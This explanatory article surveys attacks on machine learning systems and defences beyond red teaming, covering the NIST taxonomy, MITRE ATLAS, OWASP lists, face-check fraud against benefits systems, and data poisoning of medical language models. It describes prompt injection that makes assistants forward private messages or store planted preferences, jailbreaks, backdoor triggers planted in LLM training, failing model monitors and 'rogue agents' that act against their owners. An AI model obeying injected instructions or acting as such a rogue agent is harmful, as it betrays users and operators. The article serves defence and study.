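# Defences against attacks on machine learning systems beyond red teaming in high-stakes use

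## The classes of attack, and why testing alone is not enough

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning system follows statistical patterns that a computer extracted from examples, rather than rules that a programmer wrote, and this makes it open to attacks that ordinary software is not. An attacker can alter the system's inputs, corrupt the examples from which it learns, extract information it holds, or plant instructions in documents it processes. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, and public agencies use them to check identities. These are high-stakes uses, meaning that a wrong or manipulated output can cause deaths, deprive people of rights or essential services, or lose large sums of money.

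Many organisations look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems before or after release, a practice usually called red teaming or adversarial testing. Red teaming finds weaknesses but does not remove them, so organisations also need controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent an attack, detect it or limit its damage. The choice of controls depends on the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the known attacks into a taxonomy that follows the life of a model from training to use.

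### How a model is made and where an attacker can reach it

To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects a large number of emails, each labelled as spam or legitimate. A training algorithm runs the emails through the model, compares each output with the label, and adjusts a large set of numbers, the model weights, to reduce the total error. After many rounds, the developer tests the model on emails that were not used in training. A system operator, who may be the developer or another organisation, then runs the model on new, unlabelled mail. In many systems the weights then stay fixed, but some operators keep retraining on incoming data, which lets anyone who can send data to the system influence its training.

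A spam filter is predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and building it takes more stages. The developer of a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) first trains it on huge quantities of internet text to predict the next fragment of a word. The developer then trains it on smaller sets of example answers and human preferences to make its replies more useful and less harmful. Other companies adapt the finished model and connect it to their own documents and software. A system that looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question uses retrieval-augmented generation. If the system can also take actions, such as running code or browsing the web, it is called an agent.

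An attacker can interfere with a machine learning system in four places: the training data, the model file, the user's inputs and any outside content the system reads. Training data often comes from strangers. An image dataset, for example, may be only a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys some of the listed domains can change what a later developer downloads. Many organisations also use models that someone else trained, and they cannot inspect the weights as they would inspect source code. Anyone who uses the system can choose its inputs, and a generative system that reads emails or web pages takes in whatever their writers put there. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses in language model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The model cannot reliably tell a sentence it should obey from one it should only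 summarise. Database software had a similar flaw for decades, which attackers exploited by typing commands into fields meant for data.

### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance.

The categories of attackers' goals come from classical computer security. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what its owner intended. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" more broadly than most people would, to cover both personal records in the training data and the developer's secrets, such as the weights. For generative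 systems they add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's limits on the system's outputs. They list supply-chain attacks separately.

Attacks on spam filters can target either availability or integrity. In 2008 researchers showed that an attacker could add spam messages full of words from ordinary correspondence to a filter's training data. The filter would then block so much legitimate mail that people would stop using it, which is a loss of availability. Around 2016 attackers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to train its filter to treat their later malicious messages as harmless, which is an attack on integrity. Both are examples of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants.

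An evasion attack alters an input while the model is in use and leaves its training alone. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work is described in the NIST report, studied a commercial product that flags web pages that imitate a bank or a shop in order to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the product's image classifier had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

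A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The attacker plants it during training and presents the trigger during use. Wenger and colleagues planted backdoors in facial recognition systems, using everyday objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

Membership inference is an attack on privacy in which an outsider establishes that a certain person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, the outsider learns that person's diagnosis, even if no field of the record leaks. Model extraction harms the owner of a paid prediction service. A customer sends the service many queries and uses the answers to build a model that performs about as well.

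The most common form of misuse is the jailbreak, in which a user writes a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce material its developer has tried to block. The harm may fall on people who have never used the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that a language model reads while working for a user, who is often the victim. For instance, an email might contain hidden instructions that cause an assistant to forward private messages.

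In a supply-chain attack, a small company that downloads and adapts a free language model may inherit a backdoor from its publisher. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived both further training by the new owner and additional safety training. The supply chain may stand apart from the other headings because it is a route into the system rather than a kind of harm. The headings also overlap. Prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so an operator cannot tell from a technique's name alone what is at risk. In June 2025, NIST flagged an error for correction on the first page of the taxonomy's index, which may matter to readers who cite its code numbers.

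What an attacker can do depends on what the attacker controls:

| What the attacker controls | Type of system | Attacks that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Both | Data poisoning, planting a backdoor |
| The labels on that data | Predictive | Cruder and often easier forms of poisoning |
| The model weights | Both | Model poisoning; in generative models, also stripping out safeguards by further training |
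| The training code or its libraries | Predictive | Poisoning and backdoors, above all where a contractor does the training |
| Inputs at the time of use | Predictive | Evasion, setting off a backdoor |
| Queries to the running model | Both | Evasion by trial and error, membership inference, model extraction, jailbreaks |
| Documents or web pages that the system reads | Generative | Indirect prompt injection |

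The last axis is the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data and, in the strictest version, its defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send queries and look at the answers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a model's architecture but not its weights. White-box attackers are rarer in practice, but researchers study them because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against less informed ones.

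The evidence suggests that keeping a model secret gives only limited protection. Recent black-box methods can fool an image classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries in typical cases. Attackers can also build a substitute model, work out an attack on it with full knowledge, and then use that attack on the real target, because models trained by different people for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Prompts that researchers optimised on language models with public weights also worked on commercial models that outsiders can only query. Developers still have good reason to keep a model secret, since secrecy makes attacks harder, but it does not prevent them.

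### Two other schemes: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

NIST's categories are useful for reasoning about what could go wrong, but security staff who must recognise an attack in progress more often use ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer networks. ATLAS describes an attack as a sequence of tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each phase, such as gaining first access, and lists the techniques for achieving each one. According to Practical DevSecOps, ATLAS labels each case study either "Incident", for an attack observed in the wild, or "Exercise", for a demonstration by researchers or a red team.

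Two tactics in MITRE ATLAS have no counterpart in conventional security. One covers the level of access an attacker gains to a model, from a public query service up to possession of the weights. The other covers preparation the defender can't see, such as building a substitute model. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 entries with sub-techniques included. EC-Council reports 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. These figures date quickly because MITRE now publishes a release every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with 16 companies, including banks, a hospital group and security vendors, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Agents and language models were a main area of growth.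 The project also added a filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes ranked lists of ten risks for people who build applications. OWASP (2026) released the current list for language model applications on 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. prompt injection
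2. disclosure of sensitive information
3. excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs
4. supply chain
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. exposure of hidden context, such as the operator's standing instructions
9. weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical indexes through which systems look up documents
10. improper handling of outputs

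The ten categories are the same as in the 2025 edition, though one has a new name. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, eight of them changed places, and excessive agency rose to third as developers gave models more tools. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP analysed real incidents for the first time, 7,714 of them, but still based the order mainly on a community vote, which disagreed with the incident data in places. The ranking therefore deserves some caution, and an organisation with unusual exposures should not adopt it as its own.

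A second OWASP list, introduced in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers agents. It includes hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, poisoning its memory, forging messages between agents, and "rogue agents" that act on their own against their owner's wishes. Rogue agents need no attacker, and neither does misinformation, which is on the OWASP list for language models. NIST's taxonomy leaves out such failures because it covers only what an adversary causes.

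Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sends the visitor's AI assistant a prewritten prompt, part of which is meant to store a preference for the company in the assistant's memory. That preference could then influence later answers about health or finance. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

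Under the NIST taxonomy, this is an attack on the integrity of a generative system during deployment, by someone who controls a web page and needs no inside knowledge of the model. The best class for it is indirect prompt injection, since a third party writes the text and the visitor is the one deceived. The fit is slightly awkward because the text arrives as though the visitor had typed it. Microsoft filed the practice under two ATLAS technique codes, one for prompt injection and one for tampering with an assistant's stored context. In the OWASP scheme, it falls under prompt injection, the first risk for language model applications, and memory and context poisoning, the sixth for agents. An operator could use the NIST entry to work out who could be harmed, the ATLAS codes to look for the same behaviour in logs, and the OWASP entries to decide how urgently to deal with it.

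### What red teaming contributes and where it stops

Red teaming takes several forms. Experts may attack one system for weeks, automated tools may run thousands of known attacks against it, and some developers pay outsiders for each weakness they report. The results help a developer decide how far to trust a model and what to give it access to. Testing can also close many routes of attack, so that a successful attack takes more resources than most attackers are willing to commit.

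Defences need adversarial testing just as much as models do. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs. Tramèr and colleagues later bypassed thirteen defences by tailoring each attack to the defence. The inventors of many such defences had tested them only against weak or familiar attacks. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that whoever proposes a defence should also try hard to break it, but concede that this takes so much time that many researchers do it poorly.

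The same paper notes that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment. The result may no longer hold once somebody invents a new attack, or once the developer trains the model on more data or makes it more capable. The paper therefore recommends continued evaluation after release. It also warns that present methods may underestimate what an attacker with more time, more resources or better luck could find.

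If an attack succeeds on average once in 5,000 independent attempts, a red team that makes 1,000 attempts will see no success about 82 per cent of the time, and may well report that the system resisted. An attacker who uses an automated script to make 20,000 attempts has about a 98 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers have better odds than this, because they learn from each failure.

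Testers also tend to try the attacks they expect to work. People got past the phishing detector by blurring and cropping images, which a team of optimisation specialists might not have thought worth trying. Backdoors are also hard to find by testing, because a tester who does not know the trigger can run any number of ordinary inputs and see the model work perfectly.

Testing also has theoretical limits. Modern cryptography often rests on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and some results show limits on what defences can achieve. One result cited by Vassilev and colleagues shows that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, however small, some prompts will bring it out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open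 to attack. Another result shows that no model-based detector can stop every forbidden output. These theorems don't show that anyone can find such a prompt with a feasible amount of effort, and testing and repair can make finding one harder. But they do mean that a clean test report can't establish that a model is safe. Their NIST report therefore advises organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures "beyond adversarial testing".

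Finding a weakness through red teaming does not fix it. A programmer can usually find and rewrite the lines that cause a fault in ordinary software, but the cause of a model's mistake is spread across its weights, and nobody can simply edit it out. The developer can retrain the model with the successful attacks included, but this is expensive, often makes the model less accurate on normal inputs, and does not guarantee that it will resist variations of those attacks. In some cases it is better to leave the model as it is and change the system around it.

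### Four kinds of control

Each defence available to developers and operators prevents an attack, detects it, limits its damage, or helps the organisation recover.

Prevention means keeping the attacker out or making the model harder to fool. Preventive measures include restricting access to training data, checking a downloaded dataset against a cryptographic fingerprint posted by its publisher, and training the model on manipulated examples with the correct labels. A few methods, called certified defences, come with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind and size can change the result. Most preventive measures have no such proof, and the evidence for them is that they have worked so far.

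Detection assumes that some attacks will get past other defences. An operator can screen inputs and outputs, keep logs, and watch for unusual query patterns. But Tramèr has shown that recognising a manipulated input is in principle as hard as classifying it correctly. When one language model monitors another, both may fail on the same input, so the second model may add less protection than expected.

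Limiting damage does not depend on success at either task. Vassilev and colleagues describe designers who assume that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it, and who build the rest of the system accordingly. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving the system only the access its task needs. An assistant that can read a calendar but cannot send anything out cannot leak the calendar, even if someone hides instructions in an invitation. This makes agents less convenient, because dangerous access is often also useful.

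Recovery covers what happens after an attack has worked. Microsoft took its Tay chatbot off Twitter in 2016, less than 24 hours after release, because users had taught it to misbehave. Withdrawal is the simplest form of recovery, but some operators, such as hospitals or power companies, may not be able to do without a system even temporarily. More selective repair depends on records. Poison forensics, for example, traces a fault that appears in use back to the training examples that caused it, so the developer can remove them and retrain. This works only if the developer has kept the data, ideally with its provenance, a checkable record of where each part came from and whether anyone has changed it.

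Even with all four in place, some risk remains, which security professionals call residual risk. Reducing it further usually means sacrificing something else, such as accuracy, speed, or equal performance across groups of people. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much residual risk to accept, because that depends on the use. An error rate that is acceptable in a shop's spam filter may be intolerable in a system that reads X-rays.

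## Face checks for public benefits: defending against altered inputs

In 2020 US states were paying pandemic unemployment benefits to people who applied online. Identity thieves took an estimated tens of billions of dollars within about a year, according to Krebs on Security (2021). Many states turned to ID.me, a private company whose software compares a claimant's face with the photograph on an identity document. Vassilev and colleagues report that the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for state agencies in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic images or video of a real person), or showed the camera pictures and videos of someone else. The count covers only the attempts ID.me noticed, so nobody knows how many others succeeded.

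In one successful fraud, a New Jersey man wore wigs to verify fake driving licences from several states, in one case a large, curly orange one, according to The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022). Vassilev and colleagues date the fraud to 2022 and put it at 2.5 million dollars. But the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, later reported in *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* that he filed at least 180 claims between October 2020 and December 2021, using identities bought or collected from the dark web. He sought more than 7.5 million dollars and caused losses of at least 3.4 million. The sentence also covered a separate loan fraud.

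ID.me's investigators had identified the man as a possible fraudster and referred the case to federal law enforcement. According to Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI*, the company cited this as evidence that its system works. The referral is some evidence of that, although California had approved dozens of the false claims.

### What real attackers do

NIST's taxonomy classifies both the masks and the wigs as evasion, but most research on evasion studies adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes so small that a person may not notice them. The attacker's software calculates which changes will most increase the model's error, usually from the model's gradients, which measure how the error responds to each pixel.

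Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals work this way. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradient calculations. Their other evidence is the phishing-detector study, which found 100 crudely altered pages. NIST counts 4,600 uncertain samples in that study, but the researchers' slides give about 9,000 for July 2022. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the researchers examined only a small subset of the rest by hand, so the 100 pages do not show how common such attacks are.

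The same researchers looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Attackers tend to choose the easiest method that works, and guessing takes little effort.

This evidence suggests that real attackers seldom use optimisation, but the researchers studied a queue of cases that the detector was uncertain about. A well-optimised page would never reach that queue, because the detector would be confident that the page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Defenders still have reason to study optimised attacks, which show how badly a model can fail and could become easy to carry out with simpler tools.

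### Why early defences failed

The proper test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which few early defences survived. The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors built on the assumption that manipulated images differ inherently from natural ones. They included each detector in the calculation that produced the attack. Many of the detectors missed manipulated images even when the attacker did not know a detector was present.

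A year later, researchers tested nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them hid or scrambled the gradients, which stopped the usual attack software without making the model harder to fool. The researchers approximated the missing gradients and defeated all seven.

By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences were also running adaptive tests on them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences that had been tested this way. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. Defences for language models have since faced the same difficulty.

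On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of attacks on published models, one defence from 2020 classifies 93.79 per cent of ordinary images correctly but only 0.26 per cent of attacked ones. Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have held up better: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training. For each training image, software searches step by step for the small change that most increases the model's error, cutting the change back whenever it exceeds a fixed limit. The developer then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label, and repeats the search in the next round because the updated model has new weak points.

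In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all changes δ no larger than ε,

where x is the image, y its correct label, f_θ the model and L its error. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, and the outer minimum is the developer's reply. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the result is only as good as the search, and the repeated searches make training expensive.

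RobustBench's best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and lorries. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8. In April 2026 the figures included these:

| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
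| First-ranked model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best defence on the simplest well-known benchmark still fails on more than a quarter of images. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training, and it still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). RobustBench ranks another model second because its score falls from 75.28 per cent under the standard attacks to 73.10 per cent under a stronger one.

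The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is also larger than the table suggests. Its model with standard training is old, and the best ordinary models now reach 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65 per cent on unaltered images, so they make more than twelve times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the ten most robust models average 77.94 per cent, against 91 per cent for the best ordinary model. Some of the gap comes from comparing different designs. All 30 robust ImageNet models together average 17.9 points below the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same design.

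These figures are for general photographs and do not show how a face matcher would perform. But a similar trade-off in a benefits system would mean turning away more genuine claimants to stop more impostors.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this and poor scaling to large models among the method's main limits. A developer could add photos of people in disguise to the training data, but these would cover only the disguises somebody had thought to photograph.

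### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a certified defence, so its protection does not depend on which attacks the developer tried. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to build it from any existing classifier. To classify an image, the operator makes many copies and adds random noise to every colour value in each. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The operator then runs the classifier on all the copies and takes the most common answer.

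Suppose the most common answer has probability pA and the second most common has probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 nine times in ten. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

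R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof starts from the fact that shifting an image also shifts the whole cloud of its noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case for the defender, the boundary between the two answers is a flat plane perpendicular to the shift. A shift of length d then reduces the share of copies with the original answer from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, that share falls to one half when d is 0.64, so the majority can change only beyond that distance. No other boundary lets a shorter shift change the majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from σ, pA and pB alone.

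The formula measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change one value by about 163, 100 values by about 16 each, or 1,000 values by about 5 each. If the attacker changes every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels equally, each can move by only about 0.4.

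Within that limit, the guarantee covers every pattern of changes, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. It establishes only that the original answer will stay the same, not that it was right. The operator must estimate pA and pB from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small, adjustable chance of error.

A wig changes an image far more than the guarantee covers. If it covered a tenth of a 224 by 224 image and changed each colour value there by 50, the total change would be about 24, nearly 40 times the certified radius. More noise would increase the radius but also hide details the classifier uses. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, the version with σ = 0.25 classified 67 per cent of ordinary images correctly and could certify 49 per cent against changes of up to 0.5. The version with σ = 1 classified 44 per cent correctly and could certify 12 per cent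 against changes of up to 3.

Newer versions of smoothing use a second model to remove the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25, up from 89.8 per cent, though this was on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. Researchers have also adapted smoothing to defend against false labels in training data.

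### Formal verification

In formal verification, an engineer states a property of a finished model, such as "no change smaller than r alters the answer for this image", and uses software to try to prove it. Exact methods translate the network's arithmetic into logical constraints and search for a counterexample. If the software proves that none exists, the property holds. The search becomes unmanageable as networks grow. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes for each input.

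Conservative methods are faster. They pass the whole set of permitted images through the network at once, computing at each layer a region that contains every possible result but may be larger than necessary. If the entire final region gives one answer, the software certifies the image. Otherwise it declines, sometimes even when no attack could change the network's answer. Training a network so that such a method can certify it has lowered its accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench lists one such model from 2020 that provably resists attack on 32.24 per cent of CIFAR-10 images but correctly classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered ones.

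Another conservative method limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes. Suppose a face matcher answers "match" when its score f(x) is above zero, and the score can never change by more than K times the change in the image. Then no change smaller than the radius |f(x)|/K can flip the answer. An engineer can get a value for K by multiplying the limits of the individual layers, but in an ordinary network the product is so large that the radius is too small to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the product small by using layers that rotate or shift their inputs without stretching them. Most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million weights, while *LipNeXt* has versions with one to two billion. On ImageNet, it improved certified accuracy over earlier models of its type by up to 8 per cent at a radius of 1.

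That result weakens the long-standing objection that deterministic certificates work only for small networks. It doesn't help much against masks and wigs, because the proof still covers only small changes to an image's pixel values. Other parts of the system have to protect against larger changes.

### Controls around the face matcher

A man in a wig who presents a forged licence may be using his own photograph with a false name. The face matcher would then be correct to report a match, and the wigs would serve to make one man look like several. Because he is a live person, a check for one would not stop him either.

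NIST now has detailed rules for this kind of service. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, wrote them for US federal agencies and the identity providers those agencies use. Other organisations may adopt them voluntarily, and they do not automatically bind a state benefits office. A provider that uses the following automated checks must meet these limits:

| Check | Errors that let a fraudster through | Errors that block or flag a genuine person |
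|---|---|---|
| Comparing a face with one photograph | 1 in 10,000 at most | 1 in 100 at most |
| Detecting masks, photographs and other fakes held up to the camera | Fewer than 7 in 100 | No limit in this rule |
| Detecting forged documents | 10 in 100 at most | 10 in 100 at most |
| Searching all enrolled faces for duplicates | No limit in this rule | 1 in 1,000 at most |

The first limit covers how often the software confuses one person with another, so a low rate gives little assurance against someone in a lifelike mask. The second check, presentation-attack detection, is meant to catch such disguises and is often called a liveness check. If all 80,000 attempts of late 2020 had resembled the attacks used in testing, a system that barely met the liveness limit could have let through up to 5,600. The limit for forged documents is looser. If the liveness and document checks failed independently,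 a fraudster who had to beat both would succeed less than once in 100 attempts, but a skilled forger is likely to be good at beating both.

A fraudster can also bypass the camera and feed a forged video into the connection. NIST added controls against this in the latest revision of the guidelines. Providers must look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered phone, and must analyse all submitted images and video for manipulation. They must also test their automated detectors on known forgeries and tell client agencies, on request, how many the detectors missed. Temoshok and colleagues concede that live capture and liveness checks cannot stop every such attack.

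A second check through a different channel would probably have done more against the wig fraud. The provider can post a code to an address that appears on the identity document and that an authoritative source confirms, and the applicant must then enter the code. The New Jersey man had his benefits sent to addresses he controlled, but a code sent to the address on official record should have gone to the real person. Family members can still intercept such letters, and criminals can redirect mail. The middle of NIST's three assurance levels allows providers to use the posted code instead of automated face comparison. They may also use both, which seems worth the delay for a benefits programme under heavy attack. Whichever they use, providers must notify the person at a confirmed address or phone number after a successful check and explain how to dispute it, but this notice helps victims only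 after the fraudster has an account.

The search for duplicate faces is also optional, although it is the check aimed most directly at one person using many names. It will sometimes flag an innocent person, such as a twin, so a provider may not refuse anyone because of a match until a human has reviewed it. Reviewers must train on realistic cases, including relatives and lookalikes, and pass an assessment every year. In live video sessions, they must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face, because this may make a deepfake break up.

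Combining quick checks with slower ones also makes attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, in which the first layers block bulk attacks and only a few cases reach the most elaborate models. The verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker cannot easily learn which change made the difference. If an identity provider immediately told applicants exactly why they were rejected, fraudsters would get that information, but genuine applicants need to know what went wrong.

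At the permitted error rate of 1 in 100, face comparison could wrongly reject 10,000 out of a million honest claimants, so genuine applicants have a large stake in how well exceptions are handled. The error rate for any group by sex, age or skin tone may be at most 25 per cent worse than the overall rate. Providers must offer a way to complain and have problems put right, but the guidelines only recommend that people who fail the automated comparison be able to turn to a trusted referee, a trained person who can decide on other evidence. Techdirt complained that ID.me had too few people for this work.

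## Medical language models: defending the training data

Data poisoning changes the model itself, so one attack can affect everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a fraudster who gets past a face matcher by wearing a wig leaves the model unchanged. Language models are especially exposed because they "heavily rely on unverified training data", as Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, warns. In medicine, an attacker can do harm simply by adding false claims about treatments to that data.

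### False medical claims in The Pile

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 (Alber et al.), Oermann's team simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They replaced a small part of it with medical misinformation and examined the resulting models. According to the trade press report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens (words or fragments of words), or one in 100,000, was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors.

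The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful answers to prompts meant to elicit them. The increase is modest, but the poisoned models scored as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed it. The review also describes the attack as cheap and technically simple.

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so false claims about a few topics barely change it. If 10 questions out of 1,000 cover the poisoned topics and the model now gets half of those wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point. Exam-style questions may also miss the problem because a model can pick the right option from a list and still write something false when a patient asks an open question.

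Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers instead. Their software compares the claims in each answer with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the established relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. It flags claims that the graph does not support. According to the same review, the check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of warnings that are correct. Together, the two figures imply that about 80 per cent of the warnings were correct. If harmful answers are rarer in a hospital than they were in the test, a larger share of the warnings will be false.

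A check of this kind works however the false claim got into the model, and it also catches honest mistakes. But it depends on the graph being complete and current, so a correct statement about a new treatment may look unsupported. It can also miss an answer that leaves out a vital warning, because that answer may contain no false claim to flag.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), concludes that training on even a small amount of misinformation can produce models that endanger patients.

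### How many poisoned documents it takes

Alber and colleagues measured their poison as a share of the training data. This makes large models look hard to attack, because even a tiny share of a huge dataset is a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

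The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with double the number of tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

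The planted backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, the latter being about a sixth of the share in the Alber study.

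The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and for fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Whether the team fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues studied narrow behaviours that are easy to measure, and more complicated ones may need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

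It is also unclear how far the result applies to medical misinformation. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts the poisoned documents, whereas a false claim about a common drug is contradicted by every accurate text on that drug. The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may therefore grow with the amount of accurate information on a topic, which would leave rare diseases less protected than common ones.

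### Does the poison get in, and does it last?

Poisoned text has to get through a developer's data processing before it can do harm. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text planted in public comment sections would get through. The researchers used saved copies of web pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed a standard set of filters. The overall chance is therefore about 0.13 per cent per page. To get 250 documents into the final dataset, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

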